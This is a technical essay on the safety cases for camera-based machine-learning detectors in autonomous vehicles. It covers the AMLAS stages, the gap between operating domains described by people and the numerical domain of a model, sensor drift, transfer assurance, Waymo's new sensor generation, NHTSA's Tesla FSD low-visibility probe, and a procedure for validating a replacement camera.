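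### The input path in the six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages and illustrates them with a stop-sign detector. Each stage ends with a template of linked claims, which engineers complete with their own evidence. The paper does not treat the input path as a separate topic, so the last column of the table applies the AMLAS stages to it.

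| Stage | Purpose | Task for the input path |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system, its environment and its safety requirements | Specify the sensor, its mounting and all processing |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the safety requirements into measurable ones for the model | Specify how much the exposure, focus, calibration and timing may vary |
| 3. Data | Set requirements for the data, then collect and check them | Specify which cameras and software may supply data, and test how well these match production |
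| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Record the decoding, resizing and augmentation, and the origin of any starting weights |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently of its developers | Test with images from the production camera, prepared as on the vehicle |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and watch over it in use | Test on the vehicle's computer and monitor the inputs |

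The claims hold only in the context that stage 1 records. If the system description mentions only a front camera, a change of supplier doesn't contradict it, so nobody has to reopen the argument. The description should therefore name the sensor, lens, firmware and preparation software.

The wording of the safety requirements also matters. In the example, the detector has to find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. If testers average over all signs, a detector that never finds 5% of the signs can still pass. A mismatch can cause such consistent misses, for instance if a new colour filter makes faded signs look brown.

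For stage 2, Paterson and colleagues require an mAP of at least 0.90 under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The levels they list for these six features give 1,728 combinations. They name sensor noise as another possible dimension, but all six features in their example describe the world rather than the camera. Adding three exposure settings and two resizing methods would give 10,368 combinations, so engineers would have to select the most important ones.

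The example is weakest in its treatment of data in stage 3. One requirement is that the images be sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera. The images come from a different camera, and the evidence offered is that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. But cameras with the same resolution can still differ in tone curve and bit depth. Even if a model were similarly accurate on both cameras, it could make different mistakes on each, as Cidon and colleagues found with phones. Paired recordings from both cameras would be far better evidence. Paterson and colleagues take more care over a difference that people can see. Because the images were taken in Germany, they remove road signs that do not exist in the United Kingdom. The example is only an illustration, but a real project could easily make the same choice.

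In stage 4, the developers start from the weights of a network built for a truck because they consider the driving scenes similar. The truck's camera may also have influenced those weights, so the developers should record in the development log which camera it was.

The template for stage 5 includes the claim that the test platform is "sufficiently representative of the operational platform". A requirement for images from the production camera fits naturally under this claim. Paterson and colleagues also allow synthetic fog where real images are unavailable. But fog added to a finished image doesn't affect the camera's exposure control as real fog would, so some real foggy images are still necessary.

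For stage 6, engineers list their assumptions about the sensors, computer and software libraries, and check them against the finished vehicle. In the example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights with less precision, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer. If they feed it stored images, the tests cover the software from the point where the images enter, but not the camera. Engineers carry out the same checks for every later update.

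Stage 6 also includes monitoring, and Paterson and colleagues want monitors that match the description of the operating environment. A monitor built only from that description might check rain, road type and speed, but would not detect a new tone curve on a dry road. They list monitoring that keeps the evidence valid throughout a system's life as an open question.

### What current guidance asks for

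The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, publishes objectives for autonomous systems. Objective ARC1-2 in the January 2022 edition is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated" (SCSC, 2022). Developers have to detect such inputs and respond to them appropriately.

According to SCSC, an input can be inconsistent because the development data cover the intended domain poorly or because the system is operating outside that domain. ARC1-2 concentrates on operation outside the domain, while objectives on training data deal with poor coverage. A new camera on familiar streets fits neither description well, because the car is inside its intended domain and the data may include every type of street, though recorded with a different camera. The neighbouring objective ARC1-1 covers failures of the parts that supply the inputs, so it does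 not apply to a new camera that works correctly. ARC1-2 is worded broadly enough to include this case, so developers should address it there.

SCSC distinguishes inconsistency from a change in how often things appear in the data. For example, if developers add synthetic images of rare objects, these objects will be more common in the training data than on the road. This doesn't necessarily make the model's answer to any single image less valid.

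The simplest check that SCSC describes records the lowest and highest value of each input feature in the development data and accepts any input within those ranges. SCSC warns that the ranges may include large regions with no data. For photographs, the check would be almost useless, since nearly every pixel is black in some image and white in another. Alternatives include estimating the distance to the nearest known sample, training a classifier to recognise inconsistent inputs, and comparing the outputs of several separately trained models.

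Some of the suggested responses do not suit a persistent mismatch. Reusing the last good input helps if one frame is corrupt, but not if every frame has the wrong colours. Replacing the input with the closest consistent one is a form of live conversion, and the replacement may no longer show the pedestrian. Taking the value from another sensor or declaring the output invalid is safer, provided the vehicle can operate without the camera. SCSC does not yet consider its objectives "proven through use".

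ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported this work, which considers how to verify and validate machine-learning components. They cite a committee draft, so their description is not a reliable guide to a manufacturer's obligations.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning guidance into regulatory material. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, uses Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper on machine learning as its basis. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's paper for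 a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) lists the 2025 proposal and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The wording is therefore likely to change, so developers should record which issue their safety case follows.

### A domain for people and a domain for the model

In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid cite Issue 02 as one of several documents that rely on a rigorously defined ODD, and argue that this reliance is misplaced.

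In conventional engineering, the makers of a physical component design it for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers, and can act when conditions become unsuitable. Neither safeguard works for a neural network, because it doesn't understand its surroundings and its actual domain consists of numerical arrays, which an operational design domain (ODD) written in human terms does not describe.

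Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which the detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the 2018 fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path. They argue that a more precise ODD, more tests of unusual cases and more training data may close some gaps, but do not remove the underlying difference between the two domains. These measures may also cost too much for the benefit they bring, and can create false confidence.

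They propose to use the human-described domain for the initial design, then probe the trained model to find where it works. Safety engineers would examine each gap between the two and look for protection elsewhere in the system. Retraining would be justified only if the gap is dangerous and they find no better protection, because a retrained model may have different gaps, and the engineers would have to update the safety analysis.

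Someone has to translate the model's internal representation into an approximate description of the world. For example, if probing shows that a detector fails whenever one of its internal features exceeds 3.1, safety engineers cannot judge the danger until they know which streets or pedestrians produce such values. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this translation is.

Monitoring poses a related problem, because software must interpret real sensor data to decide whether the vehicle is still inside the model's domain. If the gap is "dark coats in front of dark walls", the monitor must find the coat, which is what the detector fails to do. Ryan and McDermid also leave open how many brief departures from the domain are tolerable. They warn against assuming that fog or rain is as difficult for the model as it is for people.

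The evidence in earlier sections supports much of their diagnosis. Changes in bit depth or resizing can harm a detector without altering anything that an ODD mentions. The Tempe crash is weaker support, since a person pushing a bicycle is easy to describe, and a more complete human-made list of road users could have included one.

Engineers can probe the effects of at least a few chosen image properties. For example, they can map where a detector works as tone curves and compression levels vary, much as Vardal and colleagues did for haze and blur. This finds gaps only in the properties they choose to vary. Measuring how far images are from the training data can't replace these tests, because a model may still work on images that look unfamiliar, as Keser and colleagues found.

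People still need an ODD they can read. A regulator has to state on which roads and in what weather a vehicle may operate, and a company planning data collection has to send its drivers to particular places at particular times. An operator can see falling snow, but not whether an array lies in a sparsely covered region of a network's feature space. Engineers also use the ODD to estimate how often the vehicle will meet pedestrians, which they need to know to judge the risk.

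The two descriptions are compatible as long as nobody uses one in place of the other. If M is the set of arrays on which the model performs well enough, the safety case needs the claim that

p(s(w)) lies in M for nearly every scene w in the ODD.

The ODD supplies the scenes, probing explores M, and tests with the production camera and software connect the two.

Refining the ODD and probing the model still compete for a team's budget. They also conflict in practice when a gap has no usable description in words. A company cannot tell drivers to avoid streets that produce a certain pattern of pixel values, so it has to protect them by other means, such as a second sensor, a monitor or a different model.

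### Five claims about one camera

Suppose a company equips a car with a pedestrian detector that uses a single front camera. The car is meant for city streets with a 50 km/h limit. The company claims that the detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians before the car is within 30 metres of them, which leaves room for the 28-metre stopping distance calculated in the section on monitoring. The table divides the part of the safety argument about the input path into five claims.

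| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every car has the specified camera, firmware and preparation software | Parts records and a version check at each start | The supplier changes the image processing but keeps the version number |
| 2. From the same camera readings, the car and the test computer produce the same array | Replay test | The recordings skip a step that runs only on the car |
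| 3. With this type of camera, the detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians in time | Test on production cameras, one pedestrian per drive | The cameras in the test cars are not typical |
| 4. The result holds for the permitted variation in focus, mounting and exposure | Tests of single variations and of combinations | An untested combination is harmful |
| 5. The car detects departures from these conditions and slows down in time | Recorded drives with inserted faults, and a count of false alarms | A fault harms the detector but looks normal to the monitor |

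A version check cannot settle the doubt about claim 1, because it only reads the number the supplier assigned. The company could photograph a test chart with several cameras from each delivery and compare the pixel values with those of an approved camera, which would reveal a new tone curve. To detect an update that changes the processing only at night, the company would also need to photograph the chart in dim light.

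Claim 2 is necessary because companies often record test drives and run the detector on a workstation later. The replay result is the evidence that the score measured on the workstation also applies to the car. If the recorder saves images after the car has resized them, the comparison cannot reveal a fault in the resizing. Engineers should therefore record as close to the sensor as possible.

For claim 3, suppose the detector misses 24 of 3,000 pedestrians, or 0.8%. This is below the permitted 1%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.1%, so the test does not support the claim. If the detector misses 72 of 9,000 pedestrians, the miss rate is still 0.8%, but the upper limit falls just below 1%.

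Even 9,000 pedestrians provide little evidence about differences between individual cameras if only three cameras recorded them. If one camera in 20 has a poorly focused lens, the chance that none of the three is affected is 0.95³, or 86%. With 60 cameras, the chance falls to about 5%. The company could strengthen the evidence without recording more pedestrians by spreading the same number of drives over more cars.

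Claim 4 needs combined tests because, as in *SysNoise*, the effects of small changes do not simply add up. Ten variations at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, but only 405 pairwise combinations (45 pairs of variations, each with nine combinations of levels), which is a manageable number to test. Pairwise tests can still miss a failure that requires three variations at once.

For claim 5, averaging over many drives can reduce doubt about slight but lasting changes, such as the 10% dimming discussed earlier. The company also has to insert faults that its engineers did not use to design the monitor, because otherwise the test mainly shows that the monitor detects the faults it was built for.

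The overall claim holds only if all five parts are true. If the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence that all five are true may be as low as 75%, because the five doubts can add up. Collecting more examples of pedestrians for claim 3 does not help if claim 1 is in doubt. The monitor in claim 5 can reduce the consequences of an error in the other claims, but only for faults it detects. Undetected departures from the tested conditions remain a separate term in the risk estimate, as in the two-term bound for formal proofs.

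### SMIRK, a safety case in a simulator

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, in the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC and published a complete safety case for it based on AMLAS. Its deliberately narrow ODD covers rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When a simulated radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then compares the detected object with the training data. If the object differs too much from that data, SMIRK does not brake.

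The input path needs little argument in this setting because the same simulated camera produced the training and test images. Borg and colleagues could therefore state that "no normalization is needed", and claims 1 to 3 of the worked argument are easy to support. The data requirements still specify that the image format and camera position must match those on the car, and automatic checks compare the size and colour distribution of new images with those of existing ones. These checks could also be useful on real data.

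The data generation, as described, does not test claim 4. The scripts vary the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and distance, but not the camera's exposure, focus or mounting. The ODD also excludes dirt on the sensors. One data requirement calls for examples that reflect the effects of known system failures, but the listed scenarios contain no camera fault.

The most informative results concern the monitor. The table shows how it affected the detector on the independent verification images.

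| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the monitor corrected this but led to about 18 times as many misses. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement. However, the written requirement for the last row allows only 1% of sequences to fail, while the results table allows 3%. Under the 1% limit, the detector alone passes and the detector with the monitor fails.

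According to the class scores, 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added involved the only man in the verification data, a construction worker. The training images contained three other people in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker's clothing as unusual. He is inside the human-described ODD, which includes road workers, but apparently outside the numerical domain that the monitor learned. This is a small example of the difference that Ryan and McDermid describe.

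Counting single frames may understate the problem, because once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it. One false rejection of the worker could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 planned scenarios with pedestrians, four of which featured the worker, and also passed 25 randomly altered versions. It avoided a collision in 23 of the planned scenarios. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 and 20 metres from the car. Even if the 50 scenarios were a random sample, they could support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters.

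SMIRK responds to an alarm in the opposite way to the response in claim 5. Borg and colleagues reason that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do little about sudden unnecessary braking. This response suits a system that assists an attentive driver, but would be dangerous in a car without one. If a new camera made every pedestrian look unusual to the monitor, the monitor would disable emergency braking without any visible fault.

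Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They believe its requirements would carry over to real systems, and that the AMLAS stages on data management and deployment would change the most. A real version would need the evidence about cameras and software that the simulator made unnecessary. The radar would also need attention, because every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature and every other object had a simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures could have changed the results of the system tests.

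## Changing or degrading sensors after deployment

SMIRK's simulated camera stayed the same throughout training and testing. A real car may be on the road for 15 years. In that time a garage may replace its windscreen, the supplier may revise the camera's firmware, and the lens will get scratched. Each of these changes alters s or p in x = p(s(w)), while the safety case still describes the original s and p.

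### How the input path drifts

| Change | Speed | Vehicles affected | Typical effect on the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor generation | At once | All new vehicles, while older ones keep their sensors | Different resolution, viewpoints and number of points |
| Replacement camera or lidar | At once | One | Slightly different sensitivity, focus and position |
| New ISP firmware | At once | The whole fleet, if the maker sends it by radio | Different tone curve, exposure or noise reduction |
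| New windscreen | At once | One | Slight tint, blur or distortion, and often a new camera angle |
| Dirt, ice and insects | Minutes to days | One, or many in the same weather | Dim or blurred patches |
| Ageing of lens and sensor | Months to years | All, at different rates | Lower contrast and more faulty pixels |
| Lost calibration | At once after a knock, slowly through heat and vibration | Usually one, or a whole model range with a weak mount | Objects in the wrong place |

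To replace a windscreen, a mechanic usually has to detach the camera behind it. Suppose the camera goes back tilted 0.5° further down, and nobody recalibrates it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, everything in the image moves up by about 9 pixels. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away would have appeared 30 pixels below the horizon before the repair. They now appear 21 pixels below the old horizon position, which the software still uses, and this corresponds to a distance of about 70 metres. A network that also uses the pedestrian's apparent size may make a smaller error.

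Scratches and haze on an old lens scatter light across the whole picture. If scattered sunlight adds 5% of the range to every pixel, the dark coat rises from 3% to 8% and the wall behind it from 4% to 9%. After the tone curve with an exponent of 0.3, the coat and wall are at levels 120 and 124, compared with 89 and 97 through a new lens, so the contrast between them has halved. A check on mean brightness would show the increase in brightness but not the loss of contrast.

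Dirt is easier to remove but can be hard to recognise. A speck of mud on the lens is so close to the camera that it is far out of focus and appears as a faint, wide patch, much like a shadow. Software can distinguish the two by comparing many frames, because the patch stays in place while a shadow moves through the image as the car drives.

A monitor that compares new images only with recent ones can miss slow changes. If a lens loses 1% of its contrast each month, a comparison with the previous month never shows more than a 1% loss, but after two years the total loss is 21%. Engineers should therefore keep a fixed set of reference images from the time of approval. Comparing cars with one another can reveal one car's scratched lens, but not the effect of a firmware update that every car received on the same night. To detect that effect, engineers need images from before and after the update,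 or a release that starts with only part of the fleet.

### Keeping part of a safety case

If drift makes a model unreliable, engineers may retrain it. The old safety case may no longer apply to the retrained model, so current practice is to repeat the whole AMLAS process. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose repeating only part of it. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze many of a network's layers and retrain the others.

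Their method begins before release, when engineers go through the evidence, assumptions and context in the safety case and identify the changes that would invalidate them. They then build monitors for these changes and record the reason for each one. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, would need a monitor that detects other voices.

The second stage starts when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. Engineers assess how the change affects the safety case and document their reasoning. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this, because it requires understanding the safety case and why the monitor exists. If the engineers find that restricting operation is enough, they revise the scope of the safety case and leave the model unchanged. If they have to retrain the model, they plan the training to keep as much of the earlier assurance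 work valid as possible.

In the third stage, the engineers retrain the model and repeat the affected parts of AMLAS. If the model has to recognise a new subclass of object, for example, they gather a small set of new images, relabel some old ones and justify both steps. They may not need new assurance work for the historic data or the frozen layers. Finally, they update the monitors, since the revised case may rest on different assumptions.

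Picardi and colleagues present a concept but no experiment, and state that they have no strategy yet for partially assuring such models. They also point out that no guidance exists on when to gather data, when to relabel it and when to restrict the system's use. Their warning that even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects also applies when some layers are frozen. Those layers compute the same features as before, but the retrained layers may combine them differently, even for objects the model already handled well. Engineers would therefore still have to test the complete model on old and new objects.

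### A new camera under an unchanged model

Picardi and colleagues wrote their method for retrained models. When a manufacturer changes the camera but keeps the model, the weights stay the same and the inputs change. The middle column of the table follows the logic of transfer assurance for a model retrained on additional data, and the last column applies that logic to a new camera.

| Part of the safety case | Retrained model, same camera | Same model, new camera |
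|---|---|---|
| Hazards and system safety requirements | Keep | Keep, if the camera's range and field of view are at least as good |
| Requirements for the model | Keep, and add any new class | Keep the required detection rate, and revise the permitted variation in focus and exposure |
| Data | Keep the evidence on old data, and add evidence on new data | Keep the evidence that the labels are correct, and redo the evidence that the images resemble those on the car |
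| Training record | Redo for the retrained layers | Keep |
| Test results | Redo | Redo |
| Monitors | Revise | Recalculate the limits from the new camera's images |

The argument about frozen layers does not apply to a new camera. A frozen layer is only guaranteed to give the same output if its input is the same, and a new camera changes the input to even the first layer. The earlier test results therefore can't be assumed to hold just because the model is unchanged.

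The second stage applies much better here. Picardi and colleagues include changes to the vehicle's hardware and software among the things to monitor, and people can judge the effects of a new camera as they would those of new training data. But a purchasing department or repair shop may start such a change without telling the model's developers. A manufacturer therefore needs a rule that nobody may order a new camera type or install new firmware until the safety engineers have assessed it.

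One of their monitoring ideas is also useful for detecting slow drift. They describe a drone whose camera has six colour channels, each of which may have its own network. When three channels predict the same outcome, the probability that a fourth agrees is known, for example 98%. A car could compare camera and lidar detections in the same way. If agreement falls from 98% to 95% over 2,000 independent comparisons, the drop is almost ten times the standard error. The comparison does not show which sensor has changed, and it misses a fault that affects both equally.

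### Waymo's sixth generation of sensors

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has changed almost its entire input path at once. The previous generation, on Jaguar I-Pace cars, had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to 9to5Google. Waymo (2024) announced a sixth generation with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The new cameras have 17 megapixels, and Waymo (2026) adds that it also changed how the lidar illuminates a scene and processes data internally, and that the radar uses new algorithms. With fewer than half as many cameras, each probably covers a wider angle, so viewpoint, focal length and resizing are likely to differ too.

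In its 2024 post, Waymo states that the system learns from the whole fleet, including earlier hardware generations, and that this "drastically reduces" the miles needed to train and validate the models. This is plausible for training, because Tanaka and colleagues' detector performed better on the RoboBus when trained on data from both vehicles than when trained on RoboBus data alone. The old miles are less useful for validation because they cannot show how many cyclists the new cameras miss, although they do show how often cyclists run red lights and how the planning software reacts to them.

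The nearly 200 million driverless miles that Waymo cites in 2026 as the basis of the new system come from older hardware, since the company was only then about to start driverless operation with the sixth generation. Waymo reports that by August 2024 the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. It also says the new cameras outperform the old ones, but neither post gives a detection score for either generation or compares the two on the same scenes.

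Washenko (2026) reports in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that Waymo opened its new van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026. ABC Color's *Waymo estrena en EE.UU. sus nuevos robotaxis Ojai* (2026) put the number of these vans in the commercial fleet at about 300. In Los Angeles they drive alongside the older Jaguars (Garcia, 2026, *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*), which would allow a fair comparison of the two generations in the same traffic and weather. Waymo would need to report on each generation separately, because an average over the whole fleet could hide a problem with the vans.

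The sixth generation will also have variants. Waymo plans to put it on the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and says it can swap components to suit the local climate, such as the sensor cleaning equipment on vehicles in colder places. A test on an Ojai in Phoenix would not cover a car in a snowy city with sensors at a different height and different cleaning equipment.

### Tesla without radar

Tesla removed radar from the sensors used by Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the supervision of an attentive driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that Tesla began the move to cameras alone in mid-2021. When it did so, Tesla developed software to detect when the cameras' view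 is degraded, and sent the software to new and existing cars as an update.

This software is a monitor like those in the section on detecting mismatches, and it depends on the cameras it is supposed to check. NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

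Tesla began developing an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The name suggests that the network receives values closer to the sensor's raw readings. If so, the input path has changed again, and the monitor's old thresholds may not suit the new values. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla whether it adjusted them.

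In the letter, NHTSA also asks for evidence that a safety case would need: the hardware version of every car, any validation in poor visibility before and after the switch to cameras alone, and the number of images with fog, glare and dust in the monitor's training and test data. It asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents. It also asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, although the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers found. Finally, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, which could make a correct warning less effective.

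The file does not establish that radar would have prevented these crashes, because it does not compare cars that use radar with cars that don't. No one can calculate a crash rate from it either. NHTSA believes the nine crashes may be an undercount because Tesla's data and labelling had gaps, and NHTSA has only now asked for the miles driven with FSD since July 2024.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the validation and the radar document. Digital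 Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, whose timeline includes a crash on 13 October 2026, lists neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

### Replacing one camera

Neither company has published a comparison of the same scenes through its old and new sensors. Such a comparison should be the first step in any change of camera type. The following procedure uses the car from the section on safety cases, whose detector has to find 99% of pedestrians before the car is within 30 metres of them. The supplier has discontinued its front camera and offers a successor. (If a garage merely fits another camera of the approved type, then a version check, a test chart and a new calibration should be enough.)

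For a paired recording, the company mounts an old and a new camera side by side on its test cars and triggers them together. Only the old camera's images control the car. Engineers swap the cameras' positions halfway through and use many units of each type. The drives include night, rain and low sun, and each pedestrian is counted once. The detector and the preparation software stay the same except for the new camera's calibration values. If the new camera needs a new driver program, engineers run a replay test first.

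A **regression test** looks for regressions, which are cases that worked before a change and fail after it. Here, a regression is a pedestrian whom the detector finds in time with the old camera but not with the new one. The table shows an invented result.

| | Pedestrians | Missed with old camera | Missed with new camera | Missed only with old | Missed only with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 8,100 | 60 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
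| Dusk | 900 | 12 | 34 | 2 | 24 |
| All | 9,000 | 72 | 70 | 32 | 30 |

The new camera meets the overall requirement and misses two fewer pedestrians than the old one. At dusk, however, the miss rate rises from 1.3% to 3.8%. Detection is worse in 24 dusk cases and better in two, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The engineers could change the exposure settings for dim light, retrain the detector with the new recordings, or convert old data to resemble them. If they retrain, transfer assurance applies in its original form. They could also restrict the car to daylight until they have solved the problem. They need fresh recordings at dusk to test any correction, because they used the first ones to find the fault. They also have to recalculate the monitor's limits from the new images and repeat its test with inserted faults.

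In a monitored release, the company first fits the new camera to 20 cars with trained drivers and keeps the old one in other cars in the same city. If each car covers 200 kilometres a day, the 20 cars drive 56,000 kilometres in two weeks. Suppose cars with the old camera make one automatic emergency stop per 1,000 kilometres. The company would expect about 56 stops from the 20 cars in that time, and a count between 41 and 71 would be normal. Picardi and colleagues suggest frequent emergency stops as a warning sign, but a low count can be worse, because a car does not brake for pedestrians its detector misses.

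Drivers' interventions are more direct evidence. If drivers normally have to brake for a missed pedestrian once every 10,000 kilometres, the company would expect five or six cases. Twelve or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A 10% increase would go unnoticed in either count, so the release can reveal large faults but cannot replace the regression test.

**Returning to the old camera.** The company has to set the condition for returning to the old camera before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. A single missed pedestrian is unsuitable, because the requirement allows the system to miss 1% of pedestrians. The condition could be 12 interventions, or an emergency-stop count that is outside the normal range in cars with the new camera but not in cars with the old one.

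The company can reverse a firmware update by radio, but a mechanic has to refit the old camera in a workshop. Until then, the affected cars have to stop or drive under restrictions. The company must also have kept the old firmware and monitor limits, and it has to calibrate each refitted camera. The supplier no longer makes the old camera, so if the company has 50 spares, it should fit the new camera to no more than 50 cars until it is prepared to do without the old one.
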